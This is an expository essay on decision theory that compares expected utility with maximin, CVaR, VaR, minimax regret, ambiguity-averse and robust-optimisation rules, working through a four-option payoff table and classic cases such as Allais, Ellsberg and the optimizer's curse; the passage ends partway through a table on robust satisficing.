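# Alternatives to expected utility: guaranteeing a floor, or maximising the chance of being right

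## One decision scored by several rules

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. The agent can be a person, a company or any other body that acts on a single set of interests. The standard answer is that it should maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent rates how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies each rating by the outcome's probability and adds the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose well given what one wants. Two of the four challenges it describes matter here. An agent may have no precise probabilities, and it may care about more than the average, for instance about how bad the bad cases are.

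The alternatives to expected utility mostly use the same numbers in a different way. Some score an option by its worst outcome, or by the average of its bad outcomes. Others score it by how often it succeeds, ignoring the size of each success.

### Options, states and payoffs

Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Five good eggs have been broken into a bowl, and a sixth, still whole, lies beside it. The cook has three options: break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are all the ways the world might be that matter to the choice, and exactly one of them is true. Here there are two, because the egg is either good or rotten. Each pair of an option and a state has an outcome. If the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the five good eggs and leaves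 no omelette, while breaking it into the saucer saves the five but leaves a saucer to wash.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. From here on, an option's "payoff" is the number it yields in a given state, and higher is always better. The example below has four options and three states, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Option | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (60%) | State 3 (10%) |
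|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 52 | 52 | 52 |

Five rules give the following scores. Bold marks the highest in each column.

| Option | Expected utility | Worst payoff (maximin) | Average of the worst 20% (CVaR) | Level reached with 80% probability (VaR) | Chance of being the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **65** | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30% |
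| B | 55.8 | 0 | 31 | **62** | **60%** |
| C | 59 | 50 | **55** | 60 | 0% |
| D | 52 | **52** | 52 | 52 | 10% |

### How each rule arrives at its score

Expected utility is calculated by multiplying each state's payoff by its probability and adding the results. For A this is 0.3 × 130 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 65, and 39 of the 65 come from state 1. The main argument for the rule is that it follows from a short list of axioms about consistent preferences.

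An agent that maximises expected utility can still be cautious about money. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money grows with its logarithm, so each extra pound adds less than the one before. If the payoffs in the table were pounds, replacing them with their logarithms would make C the best option, as good as a sure £58.90, compared with £53.20 for A. But the numbers in the table are utilities, which already include this adjustment, so any further caution has to come from a different rule.

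Maximin selects the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 20, 0, 50 and 52, so it selects D. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it would still select D if state 3 had one chance in a million. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a softer version, which ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best payoffs. His rule selects D if the weight on the best payoff is below 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and 0.3, and A if it is above 0.3.

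Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases. When α is 20%, the worst cases for A are 10% with a payoff of 20 and 10% with a payoff of 40, so its CVaR is 30. For C, they are 10% at 50 and 10% at 60, so its CVaR is 55. The rule selects D when α is 10% and A when α is 100%, where CVaR is the plain average over all cases.

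Value at risk, or VaR, is the highest payoff level that an option reaches with probability at least 1 − α, which is 80% when α = 20%. B pays 62 in states 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 90%, so its VaR is 62. A also has a 90% chance of reaching 40, but only a 30% chance of reaching its next level, 130, so its VaR is 40.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that the option with the highest VaR is the one maximin selects after the agent sets aside a suitable group of states with total probability of at most α. In this example the agent can set aside only state 3, because each of the other states is too likely. The worst payoffs in the remaining two states are 40, 62, 60 and 52, so maximin selects B.

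Setting state 3 aside also removes B's zero from the VaR calculation. If that zero were minus a million, B's VaR would still be 62, though its expected utility would fall to about minus 100,000. Simeone notes that, in general, VaR limits how often an option falls short of the level but doesn't measure how severe the shortfall is. He proposes CVaR for that.

The target rule reverses VaR by fixing a payoff level and maximising the probability of reaching it. A target of 100 selects A, the only option that can reach it. A target of 61 selects B, and 52 selects D. No target makes C the sole winner, although C ties with B or D at several levels.

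The last column of the table gives the probability that each option is the best one available, which statisticians call the probability of correct selection. A is best in state 1, B in state 2 and D in state 3, so B scores 60%, the probability of state 2. C is never the best option, so it scores 0. Its payoff is only 2 below the best in states 2 and 3, but the rule ignores how close an option comes. An option's score also depends on the other options available. If B were removed, C would be the best option in state 2, and its score would rise from 0 to 60% even though its payoffs had not changed.

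An agent that does want to give credit for near misses can choose the option with the lowest expected opportunity cost, the average amount by which an option falls short of the best one. For A the shortfalls are 0, 22 and 32, with an average of 16.4; the averages for C, B and D are 22.4, 25.6 and 29.4. Expected utility always gives the same order, because an option's expected opportunity cost is a fixed number (here 81.4, the average of the best payoff in each state) minus its expected utility. Savage proposed a more pessimistic rule, which minimises the largest shortfall. It also selects A, whose largest shortfall is 32, against 68, 70 and 78 for B, C and D. A worst-case rule can therefore favour the riskiest-looking option if the agent is guarding against regret.

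When the rules disagree, a majority vote among them can settle the choice. It does in this example, because C beats each of the other three options on three of the five rules in the table. Luce and Raiffa give a case in which it fails. Their three options pay (2, 12, −3), (5, 5, −1) and (0, 10, −2) across three states. They score these by maximin, by Hurwicz's rule with a weight of one quarter on the best payoff, and by a plain average that treats the states as equally likely. Each rule selects a different option. A majority of the rules ranks the first option above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, so whichever option the agent chooses, two of the three rules rank another above it.

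### When one option beats another on every count

Some options can be compared without choosing a rule. If one option's payoff is at least as high as another's in every state, and higher in some state, only a rule that doesn't depend on payoffs could favour the second. Stochastic dominance is a broader notion that compares chances instead of states. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each payoff level is at least as high, and higher for some level.

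A fifth option, E, would pay 50 in state 1 and 60 in states 2 and 3. Both C and E always pay at least 50, but C pays 60 with probability 90% and E with probability 70%. C therefore stochastically dominates E, even though E pays more in state 3. Expected utility, VaR and CVaR all rank C above E, and maximin ties them at 50. Maximising the chance of being best ranks E above C, because E would be the best option in state 3 and score 10%, while C would score 0%.

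None of the original four options stochastically dominates another. For any two, each is more likely than the other to reach some level. For example, B is more likely than C to reach 62 but less likely to reach 50. Choosing any option means accepting a lower chance of reaching some level, so the rules can rank the options differently.

### Known probabilities and ambiguity

So far we have taken the percentages at the head of the table as given. Luce and Raiffa call a decision with known probabilities a decision under risk, and keep the word uncertainty for cases where the probabilities are unknown or meaningless. They use the sixth egg again to illustrate the difference. A farmer who keeps careful count knows that, when five eggs out of six are good, the sixth is rotten with probability 0.008, so he can average over the outcomes. A city boy who has never handled eggs, and who finds that the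 sixth is speckled, brown and oddly large, has no such probability to use.

Economists call the boy's predicament ambiguity: the agent has no single trusted probability for each state. Ambiguity comes in degrees. For example, Daniel Ellsberg devised an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100. For the same prize, most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If both preferences are strict, no single set of probabilities fits them. The first implies that red is likelier than black, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow is in both bets.

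The choices do fit a rule that uses a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of maximin in which the agent computes each option's expected utility under every probability assignment it considers possible, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. If the prize is worth 1, the lowest value is one third for a bet on red and zero for a bet on black, because there may be no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth two thirds under every assignment, while "red or yellow" may be worth as little as one third.

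The same rule changes the choice in the four-option example. State 3 keeps its 10% probability, but the agent now knows only that state 1's probability is between 10% and 50%, with state 2 taking the rest. A's expected utility could then be anything from 47 to 83. Each of the other three options has the same utility in state 1 as in state 2, so their expected utilities stay at 55.8, 59 and 52. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility chooses C, while one that uses the middle of state 1's range, 30%, still chooses A. Plain maximin uses no probabilities, so it still selects D. VaR, CVaR and the chance of being best all depend on the probabilities, so those scores become uncertain too.

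### When other agents help to decide the outcome

In the example so far, no one chooses the state, but often someone does, such as a competitor who sets a price or a colleague who decides which half of a job to do. The agent is then in a game, where each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a plan that specifies a player's move in every situation it might meet. When everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is just one of the player's options.

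A mixed strategy leaves the choice to chance, with probabilities that the player sets. Suppose two players each pick left or right. The first player gets 1 if the picks differ and nothing if they match, and the second player wants them to match. If the first player picks either side for certain, its worst payoff is 0. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected payoff is one half whatever the other player does. One half is its security level, the highest expected payoff that a player can guarantee.

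A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In the left-and-right game, no pair of fixed picks is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. Tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing alone. "Gains" normally means gains in expected utility. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) examined a broader concept of equilibrium for players who face an unknown state of the world together. According to Luce and Raiffa, each strategy in such an equilibrium must be optimal by whatever rule the players use, and whether one exists depends on the rule.

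How to read the four-option table depends on who sets the state. If that person has no stake in the agent's payoff, they are one more source of uncertainty, and the agent may be able to estimate the percentages from their past behaviour. This is harder if the person has a stake and thinks ahead. Luce and Raiffa point out that the agent's estimate of what the other person will do affects the agent's own choice. The other person can anticipate this and change course, which makes the estimate out of date. Luce and Raiffa suspect that players keep revising in this way until the estimate stops changing.

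An opponent who gains whatever the agent loses would answer A, B or C with state 3. The 10% probability of state 3 would then no longer apply, because the opponent has no reason to keep that state rare. D and state 3 form a Nash equilibrium of this game, because D pays at least 52 in every state and no option pays more than 52 in state 3. Mixed strategies would not raise the floor either, since any mix of the options also pays at most 52 in state 3.

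Suppose the other player is a partner who receives the same payoff as the agent. Luce and Raiffa treat any body with a single interest as one decision maker, and one who controlled both choices would choose A with state 1, for a payoff of 130. That pair is a Nash equilibrium, but so is D with state 3, which has a payoff of 52. If the partners cannot talk and each expects the other to stick to the second pair, neither can raise the payoff by changing their own choice alone, although switching together to A and state 1 would add 78.

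## The case for expected utility

Defenders of expected utility once relied mainly on a long-run argument. If an agent repeats a gamble many times, its average gain per round will very probably be close to the gamble's expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility describes several limits of this argument, including that people choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, and that the outcome of one round may affect the next. The argument from axioms avoids both problems because it applies to a single choice.

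### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares lotteries, each of which gives a set of prizes with known probabilities. Their theorem needs four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
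- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is identical.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates independence with an example in *On Expected Utility* (2022). Suppose an agent prefers a world of puppies to a world of mud. A coin will be tossed. Heads will bring a world of flowers whatever the agent chooses, and the agent can choose either puppies or mud for tails. It should choose puppies, whatever it thinks of flowers, because both lotteries give the same chance of flowers.

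Carlsmith defends the other conditions too. An agent that violated transitivity by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay for each swap and end up where it began. He defends continuity even when one of the prizes is death, because he thinks a small enough risk of dying is worth taking to eat at a better restaurant. Completeness is harder to defend, because an agent may have no view about how two very different lives compare. Carlsmith answers that an agent that won't compare them leaves the choice to something else.

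Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meeting all four conditions acts as if it were maximising its average utility on some scale. On one such scale, the best prize has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. To find the utility of any other prize, we consider a gamble between the best and worst prizes. The utility is the chance of winning the best prize that would make the agent indifferent between the gamble and the prize in question. In Carlsmith's example, a world of frogs is as good as an 80% chance of puppies and a 20% chance of mud, so its utility is 0.8. Flowers have a utility of 0.1. A lottery with a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers is therefore as good as a 31% chance of puppies and a 69% chance of mud, because 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

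Only the zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet scores 0, carrying an umbrella 5 and walking dry without one 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home 4. If the scores are 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

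The agent need not do any of these sums, and the axioms don't specify what it should want. Critics add that an agent with different degrees of belief can make the same choices by following some other rule. The theorem therefore supports a claim about which patterns of choice are consistent, and a weaker claim about how the agent reasons.

### Savage's sure-thing principle

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. If an agent would rather win a prize when it rains than the same prize when it snows, Savage infers that it considers rain more likely. His axioms yield a single probability for each event and a utility scale.

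The sure-thing principle is the axiom that corresponds to independence. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event doesn't occur, the agent's preference between them should depend only on their outcomes when it does. The common choices in Ellsberg's urn violate this principle. Bets on red and on black both lose if the ball is yellow, and adding yellow to each bet makes both win in that case. The change is the same for both bets, so it shouldn't reverse the preference.

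Savage's proof requires a very large set of acts. For every outcome, the set must include an act that produces it in every state, such as one that brings total bliss even if a meteor has wiped out humanity. Later theorists have weakened this assumption, but some philosophers still find the weaker versions implausible.

### Expected money and expected utility

Maximising expected money and maximising expected utility can lead to different choices. Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, offered for 9,000. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but he thought that a rich man should buy it and a pauper shouldn't. With logarithmic utility, buying it raises expected utility only for someone with a fortune of more than 49,500 ducats.

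The difference grows when gains and losses multiply. Suppose a fair coin multiplies an agent's entire wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The average multiplier is 1.05, so after 100 rounds the mean is about 131 times the initial stake. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so 50 of each leave the agent with 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.005, of its stake. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the gap to a few very large fortunes, which raise the mean while almost everyone is ruined. Runs with at least 65 heads have a probability below 0.2% but supply over 90% of the mean.

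An agent whose utility equals its wealth would play every round. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse to stake everything, because doing so lowers the average logarithm of its wealth by 0.053 per round. If it could choose its stake, it would bet a quarter of its wealth each time. Its mean wealth after 100 rounds would then be only 3.5 times the starting amount, but with 50 heads it would have 1.86 times the starting amount.

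Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, use this game to argue against expected utility. They argue that no one experiences an average over imagined outcomes, and that an agent that maximises such an average can be almost certain to lose in the long run. They propose that the agent instead maximise the long-run growth rate of its wealth. This gives the same choices as maximising expected logarithmic utility when wealth multiplies, and expected money when gains add up.

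Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility was never a prediction about repeated play, so it doesn't require anyone to receive the average. They also give a case where maximising growth leads to a bad choice. An agent with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. One divides its wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving far less than a cent. The other multiplies its wealth by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance per round of almost total ruin. The second process yields $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, but its average growth rate is lower because the ruin is so extreme. Maximising logarithmic utility leads to the same bad choice, but an expected-utility maximiser can avoid it by using another function, such as the square root of wealth.

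*The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* goes further and argues that growth rules are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Peters and Adamou expect an agent's apparent utility function to change with the way its wealth grows, whereas in expected utility theory the function expresses the agent's own preferences.

### Counting caution twice

When the payoffs of the four options in the last section were read as pounds, logarithmic utility selected C. Its average logarithm is 4.076, against 3.973 for A and 3.951 for D. B comes last because it can pay zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The caution comes from the curve of the utility function. Falling from £60 to £20 lowers utility by 1.10, while rising from £60 to £130 raises it by only 0.77.

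Suppose the agent applies a floor rule to these logarithms, choosing the option with the highest average over the worst 10% of cases. It will choose D and receive £52. But if the logarithms correctly describe its preferences, C is worth £58.90 to it, so it has given up the equivalent of £6.90 to avoid a risk already reflected in its utilities. Maximin chooses D with or without the logarithms, because it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

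The objection is strongest when the utilities come from choices between gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, because those choices already reflect the agent's whole attitude to risk. It is weaker if the utilities measure only how much the agent wants each outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One drinker can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Under expected utility, both preferences must mean that a second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both equally. Buchak therefore separates how much an agent values each outcome from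 how much weight it gives to the worse ones.

The economist Matthew Rabin found another problem with explaining all caution by the curve of the utility function. Suppose an agent would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If it maximises expected utility, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. A defender of expected utility can reply that it is a mistake to refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth. An agent with logarithmic utility, for example, accepts it once its wealth exceeds $1,100. This reply preserves the theory but implies that much ordinary caution about small sums is irrational.

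### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against independence in 1953. One version uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes in dollars:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 million | 0 |
| Second | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Fourth | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

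Most people prefer the first lottery to the second, and the fourth to the third. No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has a utility of zero, the first preference means that 10% of the utility of $5 million exceeds 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second preference means the opposite. They conflict because, as the table shows, the two pairs differ only in tickets 12 to 100, and both lotteries in a pair pay the same on those tickets.

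Allais thought these preferences were reasonable because an agent may care about the spread of outcomes as well as their average. Buchak defends a related view, in which an agent may give more weight to the worse outcomes. The fourth lottery guarantees $1 million. Neither lottery in the first pair guarantees anything, so the agent has less reason there to give up the chance of $5 million.

One reply is that the table leaves out regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 in the third lottery gets nothing and also regrets having turned down a sure million. If that is worse than simply getting nothing, the preferences no longer conflict with expected utility. Carlsmith gives this reply, saying that any fear or regret should count as part of the prize. But if an agent may redescribe outcomes whenever its choices violate the axioms, the axioms rule out very little. Regret also can't explain the choices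 if the money goes to a charity and no one ever learns which ticket was drawn. Anyone who still made the Allais choices in that case would have to defend them by appealing to the spread of outcomes, or change one of them.

Some defenders of expected utility treat the common preferences that violate independence as a mistake. They also argue that an agent that violates independence may make a plan and later want to abandon it.

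### When it is right to lose predictably

Expected utility can favour an option that will almost certainly fail. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, compare a treatment that would certainly save one person with a drug that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves no one. If every life counts equally, the drug is worth ten lives on average. Maximin selects the treatment, as does maximising the chance of picking the best option. The long-run argument can't settle the choice, because the drug either works or it doesn't, so funding it repeatedly might never save anyone.

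Their first argument reaches the long shot through a series of bets with better odds. Most people would give up saving one life for certain to take a coin toss that saves five on heads. If it came up heads, they would give up those five for another toss that saves 15. Together, the two tosses replace one certain life with a 25% chance of saving 15. If an agent is always willing to toss a coin to double the number saved, seven tosses take it from one certain life to a 0.8% chance of saving 128. The drug could save more people than that, with a higher probability. This argument relies on independence, since it assumes that a toss worth taking by itself is still worth taking when it depends on an earlier one.

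The second argument uses an urn of 100 balls, in which drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. For any one of them, being saved by ball 2 instead would be just as good. We can therefore move people one at a time until each ball saves ten, so that ten are certain to live, which is clearly better than only one being certain to live. An agent that cares about how much the number saved can vary would object that the moves matter, because they replace a 1% chance of saving everyone with a guarantee of saving ten.

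The third argument doesn't need that assumption. If the treatment would go to one of the 1,000 people at random, each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving if the agent chooses the treatment and a 1% chance if the agent chooses the drug, so all of them would want the agent to choose the drug. They would no longer all agree if they knew in advance whom the treatment would save. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian reply that giving one arbitrary person the whole chance can't be better than sharing it equally.

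Repeating such trades can lead to a much less attractive gamble. In a case from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, someone has one year to live. The devil offers them a 99.9% chance of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance of survival is below one in 10²¹. Stopping after ten trades would have given a 99% chance of ten billion years.

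An agent whose utility is proportional to years of life accepts every trade. An agent that assigns zero to death, one to ten years of life and one more for each further tenfold increase stops after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of survival. An agent whose utility has a ceiling can stop much sooner. The axioms allow all three utility functions.

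## Guaranteeing the worst case when probabilities cannot be trusted

Savage's axioms commit an agent to a single probability for each event, but they don't ensure that the probability rests on good evidence. An agent that knows almost nothing about an event can satisfy the axioms by picking a number and sticking to it. Several rules let the agent avoid relying on such a number. Some ignore probabilities, while others consider many distributions at once, each assigning a probability to every state.

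The statistician Abraham Wald applied maximin to statistics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes a 1950 passage in which he called it generally reasonable when the experimenter has no probabilities to start from, or doesn't know them. Wald's version still averages over some of the uncertainty. Suppose a buyer tests ten light bulbs before accepting a batch. For any given fault rate, the buyer can calculate how well a testing plan would do on average over the luck of the sample. Wald's rule compares plans by their lowest average across all possible fault rates.

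Nature, unlike an opponent, has no motive to bring about the worst state, so worst-case rules need another justification here.

### Ellsberg's two urns

One justification is that many people reasonably treat unknown odds differently from known ones. Daniel Ellsberg also described two urns of 100 balls each. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Gilboa and Schmeidler report that people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the urn with known contents. As with the 90-ball urn, no single set of probabilities fits these choices, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

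Plain maximin can't explain the preference, because every bet's worst payoff is zero. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, suggested that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. His rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, takes a weighted average of an option's expected utility under the agent's best estimate and its lowest expected utility under any distribution the agent considers possible. The weight on the first is the agent's confidence in its estimate.

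In the 90-ball urn, the best estimate of the probability of black might be 1/3, and the lowest possible value is zero. If confidence in the estimate is 3/4, a bet on black is worth 1/4 and a bet on red is worth 1/3. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 7/12, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 8/12. Whenever confidence is less than 1, the rule favours red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

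### Maximising the lowest expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose paper reached a journal in 1989, use the lowest expected utility alone. The agent has a set C of distributions and gives each option f the score

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of f's outcome in state s. If C contains one distribution, the rule is expected utility. If it contains every distribution, the rule is plain maximin.

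Suppose the prize has a utility of 1 and the agent thinks the unknown urn contains between 40 and 60 black balls. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 0.5. A bet on black from the unknown urn is worth 0.4, because there may be only 40 black balls. A bet on red from that urn is also worth 0.4, because there may be as many as 60 black balls. Both values can be below 0.5 because they come from different distributions.

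The agent could also toss a fair coin, betting on black if it lands heads and red if it lands tails. The agent would then win with probability one half whatever the urn contained, so the mixture is worth 0.5 even though each bet is worth 0.4. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if the agent is indifferent between black and red, a mixture of the two is as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty-independence. It requires an agent's preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same constant, meaning something equally good in every state. For example, replacing half of each bet with a sure utility of 0.3 gives 0.4 for the known urn and 0.35 for the unknown one, so their order is unchanged. A bet on red can offset the bad state of a bet on black, but a constant can't. A further axiom,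 uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

The other axioms are completeness, transitivity, continuity and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when it ranks options by V, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. A convex set includes every weighted average of the distributions in it. Unless the agent is indifferent between all options, its preferences determine the set uniquely.

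The decision analyst Howard Raiffa used a coin toss to argue against Ellsberg's preferences. He combined the bets on the 90-ball urn into two packages. In the first, heads gives a bet on red and tails a bet on "black or yellow". In the second, heads gives a bet on black and tails a bet on "red or yellow". Most people prefer the first package's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet both packages win with probability one half whatever the colour of the ball, so there seems to be no reason to prefer one. Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gives both packages a score of one half, because the ambiguity in the second package's two bets cancels out. The rule therefore violates Raiffa's assumption that someone who prefers each bet in a package must also prefer the package.

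The rule can also supplement a stricter test. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every distribution in the set. In the four-option example, when state 1 has a probability between 10% and 50%, C passes this test against B and D. The test can't rank A and C, because A is worth more than C under some distributions and less under others. Under the paper's second standard, subjective rationality, the agent compares the lowest values and chooses C. A less pessimistic agent could average the lowest and highest values, as Hurwicz suggested, and would choose A if it put more than one third of the weight on the highest.

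### The optimizer's curse

An agent may have reason to be cautious even when its estimates look reliable. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider three options that are all worth zero. The agent estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85σ too high on average. With 30 such options, the highest is about 2σ too high on average.

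The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler gave these figures for three options:

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 33% |
| 1σ | 0.54σ | 73% |
| 2σ | 0.21σ | 92% |
| 3σ | 0.07σ | 98% |

Their original paper had given only 0.22σ for a gap of 1σ, so the problem persists longer than they first reported.

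An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If the agent lowers all its estimates by the same amount, the same option still comes first. The choice is more likely to be wrong when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisy estimate has a better chance of being very high. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 2, and another has an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule multiplies each estimate by 1/(1 + standard error²). The first estimate falls to 0.4 and the second to 0.8, so the agent should choose the second option.

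*The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the whole group of options to determine how far to adjust each estimate. Because this remedy is compatible with expected utility, the curse supports a worst-case rule only when the agent can't trust the assumptions behind the adjustment, such as how widely true values vary.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

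The same problem arises when an agent estimates the probabilities of states from data. An option may look best because of errors in those estimates. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against this by choosing the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across all distributions close to the estimated one. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to a set of distributions built around data. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

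A simpler measure is enough for the four-option example. Let h be the largest amount of probability that might have to move between states. The worst change for A moves h from state 1, where its utility is 130, to state 3, where its utility is 20. A's expected utility is then 65 − 110h, for h up to 0.3. In the worst case, B's is 55.8 − 62h and C's is 59 − 10h, while D's stays at 52. Under this rule, the agent chooses A if h is below 6 percentage points, C if it is between 6 and 70, and D if it is above 70. When h is 10 points, C guarantees an expected utility of 58 and A only 54. If the original estimate was right, choosing C instead of A lowers expected utility by 6 units.

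Simulations suggest that robust methods reduce the optimizer's curse but do not remove it. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (2026) tests them on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. On average, robust plans still did worse on new data than predicted. The paper notes that such plans usually fall short by less than plans based on a single estimated distribution. Letting the set of distributions depend on the seller's decision reduced the shortfall substantially but took more computation.

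An agent can avoid disappointment by making pessimistic predictions, so less disappointment doesn't always mean better results. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that a robust method based on relative entropy is optimal for controlling disappointment. Relative entropy measures how hard it is to mistake data from one distribution for data from another. But the paper also cites work led by the operations researcher Henry Lam, which found that, with plenty of data and under certain smoothness conditions, robust methods can't systematically improve on choosing the option that did best in the data.

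The case for robustness is therefore stronger when data are scarce or small errors can have serious consequences. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) credits Ben-Tal and Nemirovski with an early warning, in 2000, that a small error in an estimate can make the true cost far higher than predicted. It also says that robust methods are often too conservative when extreme caution isn't needed.

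### Minimax regret

Savage's rule of minimising the largest shortfall, or regret, is cautious in a different way.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

Maximin chooses Y, which yields one unit more than X in state 2 but 98 less in state 1. Minimax regret chooses X. Now suppose the agent will receive an extra 50 in state 2 whatever it chooses. The lowest payoffs become 50 for X and 2 for Y, so maximin switches to X. The regrets are unchanged, which seems right because the agent's choice doesn't affect the bonus.

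But minimax regret can change its choice when an unattractive option becomes available. If a third option, Z, pays −60 in state 1 and 150 in state 2, the largest regrets without the bonus become 150 for X, 149 for Y and 160 for Z. The rule switches from X to Y, although the agent doesn't want Z and the payoffs of X and Y haven't changed. Maximin still prefers Y to X because it judges each option separately.

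### Robust satisficing

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed info-gap decision theory, which reverses the procedure of robust optimisation. The agent starts with a best estimate and a payoff that would be good enough. It then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still deliver that payoff. Ben-Haim calls this robust satisficing, using Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough.

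In the four-option example, we can measure the error by h, the amount of probability that moves between states. The table gives the largest h, in percentage points, at which each option's expected utility still meets the requirement.

| Required expected utility | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.5 | Never meets it | Never meets it | Never meets it |
| 55 | 9.1 | 1.3 | 40 | Never meets it |
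| 52 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 70 | Any error |

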